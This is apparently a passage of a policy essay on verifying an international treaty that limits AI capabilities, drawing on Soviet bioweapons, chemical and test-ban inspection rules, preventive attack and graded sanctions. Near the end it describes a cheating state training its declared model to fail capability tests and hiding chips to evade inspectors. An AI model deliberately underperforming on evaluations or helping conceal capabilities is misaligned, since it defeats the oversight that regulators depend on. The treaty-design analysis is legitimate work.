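The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but includes no inspections. In April 1974, before the convention entered into force, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian agency that eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and formed a large part of its biological weapons programme.

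The clearest clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that a Russian magazine reported the release that November, Western agencies alleged a breach of the convention, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Soviet medical experts gave the United States information about the outbreak only after nine years, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that there had been an accident only after thirteen.

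The West therefore had a suspicion within a year, but no right to inspect and no agreed consequence if Moscow refused. Meanwhile the programme kept going. Its true size became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described something ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview from 1999, adds that the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993. Even at the end of the decade, *Nuclear blindness* could not account for the seed cultures, the small stocks of live agent from which a factory could start mass production. (Seed cultures have an awkward amount in common with model weights, since both are small, easy to hide and enough to start again.)

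Inspections might not have settled the matter either. Daley, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe, notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Later negotiations over inspections failed because of disputes about commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Still, a right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1980, with a penalty for refusal, would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to refuse.

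Neither programme was discovered through its treaty. One was exposed after a lost war and the other by a defection, which supports Baker and colleagues' case for including whistleblowers and national intelligence among the layers of AI verification.

### What outsiders can see of the strongest models

B could also watch what A's companies release, but public models may be poor evidence of what A can do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models.

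If the treaty had prohibited models able to find such weaknesses, a foreign government that tested only the models on sale would have had no direct evidence about the ones involved in these discoveries. The announcement does not compare them with released models, so the size of the capability gap is unknown. The two companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public cannot work out how long it went without knowing about them.

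The companies are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that they don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards are sensible, but they make the commercial models an even worse guide to hidden ability, because a tester may only be measuring the safeguards. The companies announced the weaknesses so that people would replace the vulnerable systems, whereas a government that wanted to read its rivals' messages would have kept them secret.

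The episode also gives an idea of how long a response can take. Newer "post-quantum" standards do not have these weaknesses, and both companies have brought their switch to them forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Critical systems will finish earlier, but some others may take nearly seven more months. A less wealthy organisation could need much longer. If a hostile state had discovered the same weaknesses at the same time, systems would have remained vulnerable until they switched, even if its discovery had been detected immediately.

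Other clues are easy to misread. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of a state that buys a huge number of chips for a national cloud service and alarms a rival, which thinks the state is racing ahead. States can also miss a rival's real progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, partly because better algorithms had let DeepSeek use less computing power.

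### How long a lead would last

How much B should worry about missing a breakout by A depends largely on what A could do with the time it gained. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the most alarming view, arguing that the first state to control superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. The likely route is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people, and each generation builds a better one. A state that started a few months ahead might then be impossible to catch.

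In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They also report that two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the gap could widen dramatically once one country has automated its research.

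That answer is partly reasonable, because today's gap is weak evidence about what would happen after a recursion began. But forecasts of a permanent lead also assume that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or the time needed to build weapons, would slow the leader down. In an interview by Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that a great deal also depends on whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence. Even if A were far ahead in AI, it might be unable to dominate B as long as B could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. B would lose that protection if A could locate and destroy all of B's nuclear weapons.

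Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that the fear of China winning the race misreads its capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it turned out to have only a handful. Panda and McKeon warn that uncertainty about a rival pushes governments into costly planning for the worst case, though they do not predict how long an AI lead would last. Officials find it harder to leave the worst case out of their plans when the stakes are higher.

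The length of the lead makes a large difference to the error-cost formula. Suppose a missed breakout costs B 5 units for every month that A stays ahead, and a false accusation costs 20. If B would catch up in six months, the miss costs 30 and the threshold for acting against A is 20 / (20 + 30), or 40 per cent. If A's lead would last ten years, the miss costs 600 and the threshold is about 3.2 per cent. The monthly harm is the same in both cases. (The calculation assumes that B acts early enough to prevent the lead.)

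The two camps also disagree about how quickly a recursion would happen. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis expects it could take days to weeks, but they write that most projections range from months to years. With the monthly audits described earlier, B needs up to 95 days to detect and stop a violation. B would therefore have enough time to stop a recursion that took six months, but not one that took two weeks.

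### The danger of preventive attack

If B thinks it could not reverse a breakout it missed, it may be tempted to attack before it is sure that one is under way. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) presents a formal model of how states respond when a rival might be arming. In the model, peace prevails if military investments are perfectly transparent, because a state has no reason to begin a dangerous build-up if it knows its rival would see it and attack. If the build-up might go unnoticed, the state may try to finish it in secret and present its rival with the result. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

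The model depends on a delay between investing in a weapon and benefiting from it. David Lake, discussing the model on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes this delay as the window for a preventive war. Training N for 96 days would create such a delay, and B's only evidence of the training might be an unusual electricity bill.

In the earlier example, whether B should attack depends heavily on the expected lead. Suppose B would lose 60 units by attacking A's data centres, including losses from the likely retaliation, and the attack would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the breakout. If B would lose 600 from a missed breakout, the attack prevents an average loss of 300 when A is guilty, so B gains by attacking once the probability of guilt exceeds 60 / 300, or 20 per cent. If B would lose only 30 from a missed breakout, the attack prevents an average loss of at most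 15, so B should not attack even if it is certain of A's guilt.

A flag on the good test from the earlier example raises B's estimate that the other state is cheating to 32 per cent. A government that expected a ten-year lead would attack at that point, although about two in three flagged states are honest. More inspections before acting would reduce the risk of attacking an honest state, but they would use up part of the 96 days.

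Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn this temptation into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state might decide against an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They also want inspections, so that rivals do not have to rely on spies to decide whether sabotage is justified.

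MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raises several objections. Sabotage would probably delay an AI project rather than end it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The proposed warning sign, fully automated AI research, also comes very late and would be hard to see from abroad. Using a threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is also somewhat circular if B needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

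An inspection treaty that both states had already accepted would remove the circularity, but not the problem of time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better defences could make things worse. If companies protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, a situation that the paper considers dangerously unstable. AI companies ought to improve their security anyway, because it also prevents the theft of weights.

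Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the practice. Clear warnings and a gradual series of responses would at least make panic less likely. The point about the source of the danger is fair, but gradual responses do not help much if a breakout takes days, because B would not have time to work through them.

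In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over human-level AI unlikely overall, but they think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on such AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If they are right, a missed breakout could also lead to war, since A might get ahead in secret and then attack B to stay ahead.

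### How each view moves the default

A government that expects an undetected breakout to bring a decisive and lasting lead has a strong reason to presume capability. At a threshold of 3.2 per cent, a prior of 5 per cent is enough to put the burden on A. As with the earlier 2 per cent threshold, only a clean result on the good test clears A. Preventing a breakout would also require A to meet its burden before a large training run finished, and preferably before it began. The 90-day rebuttal period in the earlier clause would be far too long if it started after M was complete.

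MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These are easier to monitor than a capability, and stopping a violation at that stage leaves more time. However, states would also give up or delay useful AI that could never do X.

The view that an undetected breakout would be catastrophic also makes a presumption of capability more dangerous. Governments that hold this view are the most likely to attack on weak evidence, and a treaty that officially treats an honest A as able to do X could help them justify an attack. They therefore have the greatest need for a test that can clear an honest state. Without one, the presumption leaves A under suspicion while B decides whether to strike.

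A government that expects a breakout to give A only a short lead can accept A's declaration. At a threshold of 40 per cent, even a flag on the good test would justify only another inspection, not sanctions. B could also tolerate some uncertainty around the ceiling, since a breach discovered late would leave it at a disadvantage for only a few months. Its main risk is underestimating the lead, and it may not discover the mistake until after the breakout.

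B can also reduce the harm from a missed violation, whichever view it takes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends building resilience and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The move to post-quantum cryptography is a small example. Once an organisation has switched, a hidden model that can break its old encryption is much less useful, although a rival may still be able to read messages it recorded earlier. If such measures reduce B's loss from a ten-year lead from 600 units to 60, the threshold rises from 3.2 to 25 per cent, and B no longer has to treat an honest A as a violator at the start.

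B can prepare for the worst without presuming that A has already broken out. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) calls on national security leaders to be ready for events that could overtake their plans this decade. B could follow that advice by protecting its power grid while still accepting A's declaration. Panda and McKeon's warning applies more to preparations that threaten A, such as weapons aimed at its data centres, because A may respond by hiding more.

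The expected length of the lead also affects whether states agree to a treaty at all. Daley points out that reciprocal warning is attractive when neither side expects a small lead to last. If a large lead could become permanent, the trailing state would welcome monitoring, but the leader would have little reason to accept it. The governments most convinced that they need a strict presumption may therefore find it hardest to get the leading state to accept one.

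## Who decides an unresolved case, and what may follow

Suppose A accepts the treaty and the inspections end without an answer. If a verdict requires both states to agree, they will probably never reach one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the commissions overseeing START I and New START decided by consensus, so an accused state could block any finding against itself. The two sides did resolve their START I disputes through diplomacy and the commission, but by January 2023 Russia had not met the United States in New START's commission for over a year.

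A procedure can settle what happens next without providing new information about M. The drafters choose who votes, how large a majority is needed, how long the voters have, and what happens if they don't reach it. The last choice matters most, because a divided council will often fail to reach the required majority.

### Two ways to vote on an inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. The council is part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention. Council members may vote to stop an inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

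The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* has the opposite rule. An inspection begins only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it, and the Council has 96 hours to decide. The request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information the requesting state has gathered itself, or both. Under both treaties, neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

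Suppose a third of each council's members vote for an inspection, a third vote against it and a third abstain. The chemical inspection goes ahead, because only about 14 members have voted to stop it, but the nuclear inspection does not, because only 17 have voted to start it. A government afraid to offend a powerful country can abstain, which helps the accuser under the chemical rule and the accused under the nuclear rule.

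By default, one state's suspicion is therefore enough to justify an inspection under the chemical rule but not under the nuclear rule. Neither vote decides whether the accused state is guilty. But once inspectors arrive, both treaties require that state to make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied, so it bears part of the burden of producing evidence.

The test ban treaty also changes its presumption from one decision to the next.

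| Decision | Result if the vote falls short | Votes needed to change that result, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin an inspection | No inspection | 30 |
| Stop it after the first progress report | The inspection continues | 26 |
| Let inspectors drill | No drilling | 26 |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | The inspection ends | 26 |
| Keep going when the inspectors recommend ending it | The inspection ends | 34 |

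Once 30 members have voted to begin an inspection, the accuser does not have to persuade them again after the progress report, which is due within 25 days of the vote. The inspected state would then need 26 votes to end the inspection. Those who want anything more intrusive, such as drilling, again bear the burden of persuading the members.

### Inspections that nobody has requested

Neither procedure has ever led to an inspection. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested one since the convention entered into force in 1997. Governments have instead asked for ad hoc missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere.

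The test ban treaty is not yet in force, so nobody can request an inspection under it. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports 178 ratifications, but the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states on a particular list ratify it, and nine of them have not. Its inspectors have so far only carried out exercises. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes a six-week exercise with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, after earlier ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

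The convention's record is the more discouraging of the two, because its voting rule strongly favours the accuser. After a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes a week later without requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested one. Syria's supporters on the council would have needed 31 votes to block it.

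States do use the milder step of asking questions. In its *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*, the UK government said it looked forward to Russia's answers to questions under Article IX about riot control agents in Ukraine. A state has ten days to answer such questions, compared with 48 hours under the test ban treaty. If the answers are poor, the OPCW secretariat cannot initiate an investigation and only member states can act, as the director-general reminded the council in October 2025.

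### Triggers that need no accuser

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The data come from the Alva Myrdal Centre, the nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University where the three researchers work. The paper found that states inspect each other directly in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases. In multilateral treaties, inspectors from an international institution carry out the inspections 47 per cent of the time. Those institutions also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

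They therefore recommend a new AI inspectorate whose main activity would be continuous monitoring. It would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. An unexplained pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge. They argue that verification should not depend on a government's willingness to accuse another, because states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector.

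*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored verification in 31 agreements from the same database from 0 to 100, giving extra weight to automatic triggers and depth of access. START I scored highest, at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the exceptions had more to do with politics than with danger. For AI, the paper predicts that triggers and reporting duties will be easier to introduce than deep access to models or training data.

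Both studies were produced at a two-day research event in April 2026, and the second one's scores depend on weights its authors chose. Counting clauses also can't show which ones worked. The argument for automatic triggers is still stronger than its statistics, because more than 25 years without a single challenge inspection is hard to dismiss.

States still have to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose sensors watch 200 data centres in A and produce a false alarm at each one in a thousand weeks. That would cause about ten unnecessary visits a year, fewer than the 18 annual inspections New START allowed. At one false alarm in a hundred weeks, there would be 104 unnecessary visits a year, and A will want to leave the treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this calibration for later work. With an automatic trigger, states therefore have the political argument during the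 negotiations, before anyone knows which state the trigger will embarrass. Like other checks on computing, the trigger would help mostly with N.

### Three inspections or seven

The drafters cannot determine the setting by measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests in the early 1960s, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites, and the two governments argued over how many.

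In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven and the Soviets were again talking about two or three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the American position that tests below five kilotons could escape detection from abroad, but added that better seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

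Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections it needed.

A simple calculation shows how both numbers could be defensible. Suppose ten events a year remain ambiguous, one of them is a secret test, and an inspection always recognises a test. Three inspections chosen at random find it 30 per cent of the time, and seven find it 70 per cent of the time. By the deterrence formula used earlier, three are enough if a cheat loses four times as much by being caught as it gains by cheating. If the loss only equals the gain, at least six are needed, and seven are enough. Seismology cannot determine that ratio. But if better instruments cut the ambiguous events to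 five, three inspections find the test 60 per cent of the time, which satisfies both sides.

The negotiators never got that far. On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American and British envoys said they would accept a ban that needed no inspections, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* adds that Khrushchev would still have allowed "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations. The treaty they signed that summer left underground testing legal.

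The dispute was about more than the numbers. Allan Krass, who thought both sides were sincere, wrote in a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that Americans saw promises without adequate control as empty, while the Soviets saw inspection without disarmament as spying.

### Access, doubt and demands for more access

In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher (1999) followed the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. She found that the assumptions about verification behind American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on serious restrictions. The end of the Cold War didn't settle how much verification was appropriate. In an earlier article, also called *The politics of verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine more bluntly accused opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties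 in American monitoring and then treating them as a fatal flaw.

Real doubts can serve the same purpose. Daley, drawing on Gallagher, gives the example of muffling a nuclear test in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheat could easily dig such a cavity, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught. The science limited what either side could plausibly claim, but it did not determine how much risk was acceptable.

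Daley argues that AI makes this worse, because each part of the problem aggravates the next. A fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts their access. B's officials are then less certain that A is complying, and opponents of the treaty use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes A more afraid. Better AI helps B detect a forbidden training run, but it also helps B work out A's research schedule or weak points from data that looked harmless when A handed it over, so A has to worry about what B's future systems will extract from today's records.

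Daley's example is an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs. The effect would probably be worse for a limit on ability, since B would need to look inside M. But the argument doesn't show that the process escalates without limit. If each round of doubt produces a smaller demand than the last, the two states end up with less access than B wanted and a treaty that still works. Daley doesn't estimate how strong the effect is, and two intrusive treaties, START I and New START, lasted for years despite it.

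Daley first proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring technology and the institution that runs it should keep the answer to the compliance question separable from all other information, and should let A check what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but not across a whole treaty with a hostile state trying to exploit them. No filter can control what B's intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

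Daley also wants experts to test doubts before politicians use them. If someone claims that A could train N on chips scattered across 50 sites, a panel would try it under agreed assumptions and publish how likely it is to work, but not how to do it. The panel is useful only if both states trust it. The two sides could start joint tests of monitoring equipment before negotiating, as an international group of scientists did for the test ban. That group took two decades, and an AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles.

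Daley expects these measures to slow the process rather than stop it. The drafters could slow it further by specifying in the treaty how much access each level of suspicion allows. B would then need evidence to ask for more access, and thinking of another way A might have cheated would not be enough.

### A graded scheme for the running case

Daley also recommends graduated consequences, such as extra inspections before anything harsher. B can use the error-cost formula to find where each step should begin. For each step, B compares the extra harm to A if A is honest with the harm the step prevents if A is guilty, beyond what milder steps already prevent. The numbers here are only illustrative.

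| Step | Extra cost to an honest A | Extra harm prevented if A is guilty | B may act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Short-notice inspection | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| M under joint guard | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Sanctions | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The threshold for sanctions is high for two reasons. They do the most damage to an honest state, and by the time B considers them the joint guard has already removed most of the danger. (The table ignores the value of sanctions as a deterrent, which matters for a cheat.)

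Governments will never agree on whether the probability of a violation is 9 or 11 per cent, so the treaty would have to list the observable events that would justify each step. A small gap in the chip log would justify questions, and a large gap or an evasive answer would justify an inspection. If a government refused an inspection or a good test flagged M, M would be put under guard. Sanctions would require evidence as strong as inspectors seeing M do X or finding N.

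The three defaults then apply to different decisions. A's declaration stands at the outset and when B asks for sanctions, so B has to prove a violation. A reading inside the uncertainty band justifies questions and inspections but no finding. The presumption of capability applies if A has refused or failed an inspection. Both states then treat M as able to do X until A shows otherwise, but only when deciding how closely to guard M jointly.

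The voting rules can follow the same pattern. Suppose A and B appoint seven judges from other countries before any dispute begins. An inspection goes ahead unless six of them vote to stop it, much as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sanctions need five votes in favour, an affirmative-vote rule like the one in the test ban treaty. A four-to-three split either way therefore allows the inspection but not sanctions.

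Great powers may well refuse outside judges, and the Alva Myrdal Centre's figures suggest that pairs of states have nearly always preferred to inspect each other. A and B could manage without judges by making the first three steps automatic. B would still decide on sanctions itself, as it does today, but it would have to explain publicly why it had skipped or exhausted the milder steps.

### How a case ends

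Both existing treaties have detailed rules for starting an inspection but much less detailed ones for resolving the suspicion that prompted it. The test ban treaty limits an inspection to 130 days, including the extension. Under either treaty, the council then reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether a violation has occurred and whether the accuser abused its rights. Neither treaty has a rule for inconclusive reports, which could be the usual kind under a capability ceiling.

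Syria's case was open for more than a decade and closed after a revolution changed the government. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and by 2016 the programme seemed to be gone, according to SIPRI. The OPCW came to suspect about 100 further sites. In 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had imposed that penalty on any member. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored them in July 2026, after the new government had opened undeclared sites and inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The stated reason was a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

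Syria and Iraq looked very similar from outside because both had lied, left gaps in their declarations, and been unable to satisfy the inspectors. But Syria still had hidden weapons and Iraq did not, so a rule that closes cases quickly would have been right for only one of them. The drafters can reduce the risk of a wrong result by closing different steps in different ways.

Questions and inspections can have firm deadlines. If B has not justified the next step within, say, 60 days of A's full answer, the case closes and A's declaration stands. B may reopen it only with evidence of a later event or from a different source, not with a new interpretation of the old log.

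The joint guard needs to end more slowly, because a forbidden model doesn't decay and a guilty A would wait for the guard to end. The judges could renew it every six months, with four votes required the first time, five the second and six from then on, so that it becomes harder to keep the guard in place over an old suspicion.

The judges could approve a sanction but suspend it while A meets stated conditions, as the Security Council offered to do for Iraq in 1999. Under the test ban treaty, a state that loses its rights gets them back only when the members decide to restore them. A sanction that lapsed unless the members voted to renew it would better protect an honest state from a stubborn accuser, but under that rule Syria might have recovered its vote while the bombs were still hidden.

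Finally, A should have a right to be cleared. It could demand an inspection of itself, and B would then have 14 days to list every question it wanted answered. This deadline would prevent the kind of open-ended list of questions that Blix inherited. If A answered them all, the judges would have to declare the case closed until the finding expired. B could not use a question that no available test could answer to justify sanctions.

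An AI treaty might also penalize states that make abusive accusations. Under the test ban treaty, a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations, and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or its seat on the council. The Chemical Weapons Convention mentions only payment. Since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, drafters should probably worry more about too few requests than too many.

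### An honest state with poor records

Suppose A is honest but careless. Several drives fail, leaving 3 per cent of its chips unaccounted for in its log. B starts with a 5 per cent estimate that A is guilty, which already allows it to ask questions. If such a gap is three times as likely in a guilty state as in an honest one, B's estimate rises to 14 per cent, which is enough to bring in inspectors.

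With an inspection as accurate as the good test described earlier, an honest A has a 90 per cent chance of a clean result, which lowers B's estimate to 1.7 per cent and soon closes the case. In the other 10 per cent of cases, A gets a false flag, B's estimate rises to 59 per cent and M goes under guard. A second inspection, if its errors are independent of the first's, will probably be clean and bring the estimate back to 14 per cent, which ends the guard but justifies one more visit. An honest state faces sanctions only if it gets two false flags in a row, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening and raises B's estimate to 93 per cent.

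If A is careless but honest, it loses about 7 units on average. Under a rule that imposed sanctions immediately at a 2 per cent suspicion, it would lose 90 before anyone had investigated.

The scheme helps A much less if only the weak test is available. A clean result then lowers B's estimate only from 14 to 11 per cent, which is still high enough to justify an inspection, and repeating the same test may add nothing. Unless the deadline closed the case, A would remain under suspicion and have inspectors in its data centres indefinitely. A loses 4 units per visit, which is tolerable for a while, but each visit puts its other secrets at risk.

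### A careful cheater

Suppose A cheats and hides it well. It uses 400 hidden chips to give a secret copy of M the extra training described earlier. A keeps tidy logs, answers every question within 48 hours, and has trained the declared version of M to fail the capability tests. No trigger fires, B's estimate stays at 5 per cent, and the case never gets past written questions. Random inspections would help little, because the declared model would appear to lack the capability as often as one that actually lacks it.

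A's main risk is that someone informs on it. If a credible engineer's report is 20 times as likely when A is guilty, it raises B's estimate of the probability of guilt from 5 to 51 per cent. B should then be able to demand the joint guard without first going through questions and inspections. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to ask questions first but lets them request an inspection without doing so.

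However, the strict standard for sanctions weakens deterrence, because a case can reach 51 per cent without reaching 90. Suppose the forbidden model is worth 10 units to A if it isn't exposed. If it is exposed, A loses 10 from the guard that follows and a further 30 if sanctions are imposed. If sanctions always followed exposure, B would need a 20 per cent chance of exposing A to deter it. If only half of the exposed cases meet the standard for sanctions, A's expected loss from exposure falls from 40 to 25, and B needs a chance of about 29 per cent. A 25 per cent chance of a leak would therefore deter A in the first case but not in the second.

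The drafters could recover some of that loss by punishing offences that are easier to prove, such as giving a false account of how A tested M. If A faced a penalty of 15 units for the lie whenever B could not prove the violation itself, the chance of exposure that B needs would fall to 23.5 per cent, and the same risk of a leak would be just enough to deter A.

Inspectors could arrive too late to stop a fast violation. With 30,000 hidden chips, A could finish the extra training in under five days, while the test ban treaty's timetable gives inspectors up to six days to arrive after a request. If B sees signs of such a run, it needs the right to have the suspect chips switched off the same day, with the judges reviewing that decision afterwards.
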